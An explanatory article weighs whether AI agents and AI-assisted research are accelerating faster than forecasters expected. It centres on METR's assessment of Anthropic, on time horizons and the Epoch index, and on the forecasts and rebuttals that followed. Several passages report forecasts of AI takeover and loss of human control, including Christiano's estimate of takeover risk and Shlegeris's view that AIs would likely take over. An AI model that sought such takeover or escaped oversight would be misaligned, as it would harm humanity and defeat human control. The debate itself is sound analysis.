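# Are autonomous AI agents and AI-assisted research improving faster than forecasters expected?

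## What is being measured and what is being forecast

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. AI companies now use agents in their own research, so the ability of today's agents has some effect on how soon better ones arrive. Since early 2026, several measurements of agents and AI-assisted research have exceeded many forecasters' predictions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed of these, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving at about twice its earlier rate, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Whether such results show progress "faster than expected" depends on what each one measures and what people had expected.

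### Agents and the work of AI research

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a test, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

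Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's use of its own models, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

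Much of AI research consists of trying ideas and seeing which ones work (Tadepalli 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). A researcher thinks of a change, for instance to the way a model learns, and someone writes the code. The team then tests the change in an experiment, often on a small model, and analyses the result. The changes that work go into a full training run, which produces the next model. Experiments and training runs both use computing power, or "compute". Research therefore needs researchers to come up with ideas worth testing and compute to find out which of them are good.

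Agents do not perform all of these steps equally well. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, meaning one with clear instructions and a result that can be checked reliably, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Most available measurements concern well-specified tasks, so they cover the part of research where agents are strongest.

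### Who measures and who forecasts

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI agents can do on their own. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI and publishes a widely used index of model capability.

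The AI Futures Project is the forecasting team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the team has called METR's task-length benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The forecasts are therefore not independent of the measurements, and a flaw in the benchmark would carry over into any forecast built on it.

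The companies themselves, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, know the most because they can test models they have not released. They also have the most at stake in how the numbers look. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out.

### Horizon, uplift, acceleration and date

People who publicly debate the pace of AI tend to conflate four quantities: a model's time horizon, a worker's uplift, the acceleration of a company's or an industry's progress, and the date of a milestone.

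METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to results on over a hundred software tasks. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may need far less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. For the crashing training jobs, the relevant length would be the two or three days of human work, not Claude's two hours.

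Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of a person or team, compared with the same people working without AI. Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which a company's or the whole industry's models improve, compared with an earlier period. If AI makes a team 1.5 times as productive in both 2025 and 2026, the team's uplift is unchanged and contributes nothing to any acceleration between those years. Acceleration can also come from other sources, such as a larger supply of compute or a better training method.

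Even a large new uplift may not produce acceleration. Suppose a team writes the code for ten experiments a week and has enough compute to run ten. Agents then make its programmers three times faster, so it can prepare thirty experiments a week but still run only ten. Unless the team gets better at picking which ten to run, its models improve no faster than before. The bottleneck here is compute, but it could also be human judgment or data. Anthropic says that as agents wrote more of its code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

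In practice the bottleneck is rarely so complete, and some of the gain gets through. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, works through the steps with Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives the researcher's uplift as

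8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Progress also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research varies with labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, that leaves

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Eight times as much code thus yields less than twice the research speed. The gain would be even smaller if AI writes longer code than people do for the same purpose, which Kwa thinks it might. The exponents are guesses, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

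METR's assessment of Anthropic contains a similar gap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high, but even if it were accurate, it would be compatible with models improving only twice as fast.

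A milestone date is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can take over AI research entirely. A forecaster needs the present level, a rate of change and a judgment about what level the milestone requires. People who agree about all the data can still be years apart because they differ on that judgment. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's target is a statement of intent as much as a prediction.

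### The arithmetic of doubling times

Forecasters usually express growth in time horizons as a doubling time, the number of days *d* that the best measured horizon takes to double. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*). Anthropic describes a shift from doubling every seven months to roughly every four, and other estimates in the debate are 131 and 105 days. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, 8 if every four months, 7 if every 131 days, and 11 if every 105 days.

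The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours, roughly Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. A working month in the table is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 12 hours becomes, after a year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours | 27 months |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | 16 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours | 15 months |
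| 105 days | 11 times | 134 hours | 13 months |

"Twice as fast" is ambiguous for exponential growth, but researchers normally mean that doublings come twice as often. This squares the growth factor over a year. For example, cutting the doubling time roughly in half, from seven months to 105 days, raises growth over a year from 3.3 times to 11 times.

The choice of threshold affects the forecast date about as much as the growth rate does. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow from 12 hours to a working month in 16 months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 32. Two forecasters who agree on the trend will therefore give dates 16 months apart if one thinks automating research requires a one-month horizon and the other thinks it requires a one-year horizon.

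### One scale for many benchmarks

Time horizons come from one collection of tasks, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current collection. Other benchmarks eventually have the same problem, because a test can no longer separate the best models once they score near 100%. Epoch AI tries to get around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Old and new models can then be compared on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

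The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. If some students took both the easy paper and the hard one, their results show how much harder the second was, and everyone else's marks can then go on a common scale. Epoch AI does this with models for students and benchmarks for papers. For each model it estimates a capability *C*, and for each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which captures how sharply scores rise as models get better. The expected score is

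1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best reproduce the models' actual scores. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another, which is a good reason not to judge the pace of progress from any single benchmark.

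The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The differences between models' scores are meaningful, and changes in the slope of the trend over time are especially so. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to steady doubling of the horizon, and a line that becomes twice as steep corresponds to a doubling time cut in half. This relationship was observed in past models and could weaken. The index also shares a weakness with the benchmarks it is built from, since developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

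Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds the company's internal benchmarks and covers models it has not released. A summary of Anthropic's documentation, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI scores. To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up. METR's benchmark result for Anthropic is a comparison of this kind, and outsiders cannot recompute it without the internal scores.

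### Recursive self-improvement

Uplift inside AI companies attracts so much attention because it might lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI that then helps more with the next generation. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point.

Some feedback of the looser sort is already present wherever agents speed up research, but progress need not keep getting faster. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation helps enough to cut the time for the next by a fifth. The gaps then shrink to 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. But if good ideas also become harder to find, so that each generation needs a quarter more research than the last, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Every generation then takes twelve months,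 however much of the work AI is doing. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in a July 2026 note for METR whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### What "faster than expected" requires

Checking a claim that AI has surprised "the experts" requires a named forecaster, a dated forecast, and an outcome that can be measured in the same terms as the forecast.

The last condition is the easiest to miss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and compares this with METR's estimate of about 2. METR's figure compares Anthropic's progress with an earlier period and includes every cause of the change, of which AI was probably the larger part. If Greenblatt meant the speed-up due to AI alone, compared with a world without it, the two numbers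 describe different quantities. METR also said it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. The forecast still looks low, but by how much depends on its exact wording.

### Why the pace matters

The faster AI progresses, the less time people have to test stronger systems and make rules for them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's assessment that the acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". In the table above, the step from 12-hour tasks to month-long ones takes 27 months at the slowest rate and 13 at the fastest. A legislature might pass a law and bring it into force in 27 months, but would struggle to do so in 13.

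METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models that go much further, predicting that automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. This would affect evaluators early, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon tests on a single new model, and longer tasks are harder to build and check.

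## The case that AI research could be automated by 2027 or 2028

After METR's November report, several prominent AI safety researchers and forecasters concluded that AI might take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. Few of them lay out the whole argument in one place, but it has five premises:

1. Agents' time horizons have been growing faster than the long-run trend.
2. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers substantially.
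3. This has raised the rate at which models improve.
4. No bottleneck is visible that would stop the improvement within the next year.
5. Progress will therefore speed up further, because each better model does more of the work on the next one.

### Grounds for the premises

Forecasters had begun shortening their timelines in response to growing time horizons well before November. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters had also cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

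Ryan Greenblatt was more surprised by AI performance on software tasks whose results are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long. He had also thought progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster, partly because such useful agents would speed up research.

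Evidence that AI models speed up AI research comes largely from the researchers who use them. According to the AI Futures Project's August update, Anthropic's staff surveys gave a coding uplift of 1.25 times for a model from September 2025 and 4 times for one from April 2026. The project's forecasters suspect that staff overestimate their uplift, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. The two figures are only loosely comparable, however, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says, citing Anthropic, that Claude was doing almost none of the company's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. One Anthropic researcher said some promising new directions came about because "people can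 spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the uplift from AI must be very large to produce such a doubling. This argument reasons from the speed of research back to the output of code, the reverse of Kwa's calculation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

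Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra assumes 2 to 3 times. If labor and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and only labor gets a boost, the uplift to labor has to be the square of the gain:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

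Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra therefore guesses that uplift is now around 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than ten times the staff. Cotra says the estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that METR's doubling is correct. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.25.

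METR considered algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data as possible bottlenecks, and saw no evidence that any of them would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR adds that its understanding changed several times and that it is not confident in its current view, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a lecture that the current pace cannot last indefinitely but that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

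The last premise is a prediction that the speed-up could keep growing, from two years of progress in one year to two years in six months, and later in six weeks. Christiano supports it by analogy with mathematics. He thinks that AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and more dependent on compute, but AI companies are also putting more money and attention into automating it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts at least part of the argument. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary, those conclusions were that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but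 that the pace could by default accelerate further.

### Automation with or without a runaway

The expectation that AI will soon automate AI research does not depend on progress continuing to accelerate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response to METR, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and still projected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027. They extrapolated "research taste", or skill at choosing which ideas to try, because they treat it as the main thing that human researchers still do better.

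Their other methods gave similar dates. Extrapolating self-reported uplift exponentially puts the SAR level in mid-2028, and Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it has automated puts it in late 2027. The group's full model, which includes the feedback from automation, gave a median date of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the inputs all come from Anthropic or from METR's work there. If staff overrate their uplift, or METR misjudged the cause of the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early.

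In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an "intelligence explosion" will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, but that compute could still become one later. He thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way" and calls himself less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Even without an intelligence explosion, he expects automation to make progress two to three times faster.

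### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project published its revision on November 10, five days after METR's report. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the revision's authors, had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

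Less than three months earlier, the same group had reported that its timelines had hardly changed. METR's report was the largest reason for the revision. The group calculates that the report implies AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it historically was. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group published in a hurry and warns that the new modeling may contain errors, but thinks they are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

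Greenblatt had been more skeptical. In November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 coming true at around 6%. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up progress in 2026, and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Rodriguez also reports that Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now sees about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year. Shlegeris thinks AIs will probably take over if that happens.

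Christiano gives the same odds for superintelligence. Speaking as a private citizen to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of it within one year on the current trajectory, "if we do not slow". He put the risk of an AI takeover over the same year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. Cotra presents her most quoted line, that the evidence points to superintelligence within a year, as what a "naive extrapolation" implies if the acceleration compounds, so it is less of a forecast than these estimates. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

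The many revisions within two weeks are weaker evidence of broad agreement than they seem, because the people involved were not independent judges. They were reacting to the same report and read each other's drafts. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt in his August estimate of how fast uplift was growing. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that most people in this small community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

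### Milder versions

Mowshowitz accepts most of the argument but gives it less weight. In a later issue of thezvi, he puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody tries to slow AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thinks the updates are overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months, and he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it. He attributes the sharp movement in November as much to forecasters' earlier neglect of that evidence as to the strength of METR's.

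Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he shares one of the skeptics' main premises. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models' weakness at basic learning limits how productive they can be. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, but he still gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

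### Four milestones

These forecasts concern at least four different milestones. The narrowest is SAR, which Lifland and colleagues define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Human researchers might still add something at that point, and the AI might still be worse than people at jobs outside AI research.

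The group's milestone for white-collar automation is a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Christiano sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which he describes as systems so much better than humans at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. A takeover is an event rather than a level of ability, and whether one happens depends on what the systems try to do and how well people guard against it.

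| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down |
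| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | None reported |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | None reported |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | None; higher at full speed |

Forecasts that look far apart can come from the same view of the future. Someone might see a 50% chance of white-collar automation by the end of 2027 and, if that happens, a two-in-three chance of superintelligence by the same date. They would then give superintelligence a one-in-three chance overall, the same as Christiano, while also falling in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.

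Loss of control is the vaguest of the milestones. When Lifland wrote about being very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, readers asked what that meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, and others use it to mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

Christiano's one in three for superintelligence assumes that developers do not slow down, while his 10% for takeover leaves room for them to do so. Dividing the 10% by the one in three therefore does not show that he thinks superintelligence would lead to takeover about 30% of the time. The AI Futures Project's "likely in 2027" also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it is not the group's estimate of what will actually happen. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development and SAR does not arrive in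 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong.

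## The case that the evidence supports much less than that

Most people who doubt these forecasts accept that agents are improving quickly and that AI companies use them heavily in research, but they reject particular steps in the argument for 2027 or 2028. Some deny that long time horizons on benchmarks carry over to real work. Some think Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR estimated, or that AI did not cause most of it. Others accept the acceleration but doubt that it will lead to further acceleration.

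### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time-horizon charts may correctly describe performance on a benchmark but badly overstate what agents can do in AI research. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies, where the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time are less than a thirtieth as long as benchmark scores suggest.

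Naam blames much of the gap on how people build benchmarks. A program has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong, so the tasks are tidier than most real work. METR also measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. A specialist may need as little as a tenth of that, but this difference is too small to explain a thirtyfold gap by itself.

A constant gap between horizons on the benchmark and in real work would delay automation rather than prevent it. Naam's figure for OpenAI, a factor of 33, is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, real work would reach the benchmark's present level in only about 20 months. Naam makes the same point about a hundredfold gap, which is about seven doublings. His case therefore rests mostly on his further claim that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. He bases this claim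 on OpenAI's data from June to October, a short period for judging an exponential trend.

Naam's argument also does less to weaken the premise that AI speeds up researchers. An agent that can be trusted only with short tasks may still save a lot of time if a researcher hands it hundreds of them. Naam calls current capabilities impressive and says the forecasters he criticizes have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

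In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson asks whether AI's gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to other kinds of work. AI may have improved fastest in those fields because their results are easy to verify. Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, not a few general tricks for learning anything. If so, an AI that excels at mathematics and code might still have to learn most other jobs separately. This is a stronger objection to forecasts of white-collar automation or superintelligence than to forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher, since much of AI research is coding.

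Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR lists the AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, but it also saw evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, gives the example of mathematics, where improvement in scores has not sped up much even as AI solves problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

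### A smaller acceleration, or a different cause

The premise that AI has sped up model improvement combines two claims, that models are improving faster and that AI is the cause. The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the size of the speedup. Rodriguez reports his point that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company's models normally gain 12 points a year, and one year a larger model adds another 6. That year's gain of 18 points looks like progress at 1.5 times the old rate, even if the models improved no faster before or after the jump. Allowing for Mythos, Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 times.

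A jump alone does not seem to fit the data. Mowshowitz says it could explain the results of the public models, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's public chart in several ways. A version with a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the points quite well. On that reading, there was a jump, as Ord argues, but progress also sped up, as METR says.

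It is also debatable whether the jump should be excluded. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026) that Mythos was roughly on trend for its size, but that being able to train such a large model usefully was effectively a break in the trend. But Anthropic had interviewed the people involved and confidently credited the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. Counting the jump as real progress therefore makes the acceleration larger but weakens the claim that AI caused it, at least in the early months.

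Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Naam argued in April that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, without the industry as a whole moving any faster. When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR says this could mean that Anthropic was catching up, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz prefers to compare Claude only with earlier Claude models, because any weakness on these benchmarks should affect old and new versions alike. That is a reasonable way to measure Anthropic's own progress, but it is less useful for predicting how fast the best models will improve, since a company that is behind can adopt methods others have already found.

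OpenAI's own figures partly support the skeptics. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. The same research also found AI assistance quite valuable, and many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

Other skeptics accept the acceleration but question how much of it AI caused. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, replies in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that inference compute, which is used to run finished models, matters too. AI companies have enormously increased it, and the models now do much of the coding, experiment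 design and analysis.

However, spending on inference is not really a rival explanation to AI, because when Anthropic pays to run more copies of Claude, the speed-up comes from both the money and the model. Separating their effects matters more for the future, since a speed-up that depends on ever-larger budgets will fade when budgets stop growing.

### Why progress might not feed on itself

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year holds only if the acceleration compounds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes perhaps the most developed argument that it will not. He and Sayash Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which people did not treat as a separate species even though they transformed society.

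Narayanan applied this view to AI research in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research it had automated. He argues that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He cites software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, yet those teams ship software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear. Similarly, individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress in science has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen that slowdown if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

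Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would keep the essential but hard-to-formalize work between those tasks, and would remain a bottleneck. His team's tests found limits in current agents' creativity and judgment, but he does not base his prediction on these limits because developers might overcome them soon.

A human bottleneck would still leave room for a large speed-up. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI did the rest instantly, research would go ten times faster. Narayanan's argument rules out a tenfold speed-up only if the human share stays fairly large. The AI Futures Project expects that share to shrink because it thinks AI's research taste is improving too. The group's straight-line projection assumes no further acceleration, so doubts about feedback do not refute it.

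Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that researchers should take recursive self-improvement seriously and that AI's abilities in their field were advancing very rapidly. He denied only that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also thinks the human bottleneck is worth protecting, and considers a fully closed loop, with no points for human oversight, an important target for regulation.

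Ball draws a related distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input in making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron. Strong recursion is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict, fully autonomous sense. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often do the specifying. But he concedes that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year than any so far, and could significantly raise the risks from the best systems.

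Compute may also limit progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes two ways the recent pace could be temporary. If the gains came from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, companies could probably not keep scaling it for much more than another year. If they came mainly from letting models use more compute on each problem, as Ord has argued, progress could soon return to its pre-2024 rate. Greenblatt has replied to Ord. METR saw no evidence of a significant compute bottleneck in the next 12 months, so anyone who expects one before the end of 2027 has to think METR missed something.

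The limits on adoption are easier to document. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on overall productivity appears small so far. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI's effects on the economy and society would take "decades, not months or years".

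In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) also expect a long lag, although they think the capabilities explosion that technologists predicted is already happening. They consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

Slow adoption elsewhere is a poor objection to the prediction that AI research will be automated, because an AI company can still use its own models. It is a stronger objection to predictions of sudden mass unemployment. Slow adoption could still slow research indirectly, because AI companies need revenue to pay for compute. Hanson notes fears that customers are not spending enough to justify current investment, and that companies will have to make big cuts to development.

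### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

All these disputes are harder to settle because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

An outsider should therefore be less persuaded than METR was. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's progress has really doubled. If METR sees evidence that is 16 times as likely with a real doubling as without one, it should move to 80%. The outsider learns only that METR was convinced. If they think METR is four times as likely to be convinced when the doubling is real as when it isn't, they should move to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, but the outsider always has to allow for the chance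 that METR misread the evidence.

That chance depends partly on METR's independence. Mother Jones notes that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access, and that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR says someone in that position would now have to step aside. A skeptic quoted in the same article complained that the report "is missing too much", and Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the most compelling evidence. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement printed by ETV Bharat, he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

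The redactions do not necessarily make METR's case look stronger than it is. Ord criticizes the benchmark scores, but according to Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris replies that these were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to the charge that METR relied too much on one chart, but it requires still more trust from outsiders, who cannot see that evidence.

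A better reply is that some doubters changed their minds after checking what they could. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli analyzed public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced. This is stronger evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up than that AI is the cause, since Tadepalli has also argued that compute for research explains much of the acceleration. dprkay was also wary of METR's chart, but still found a jump and a more moderate acceleration.

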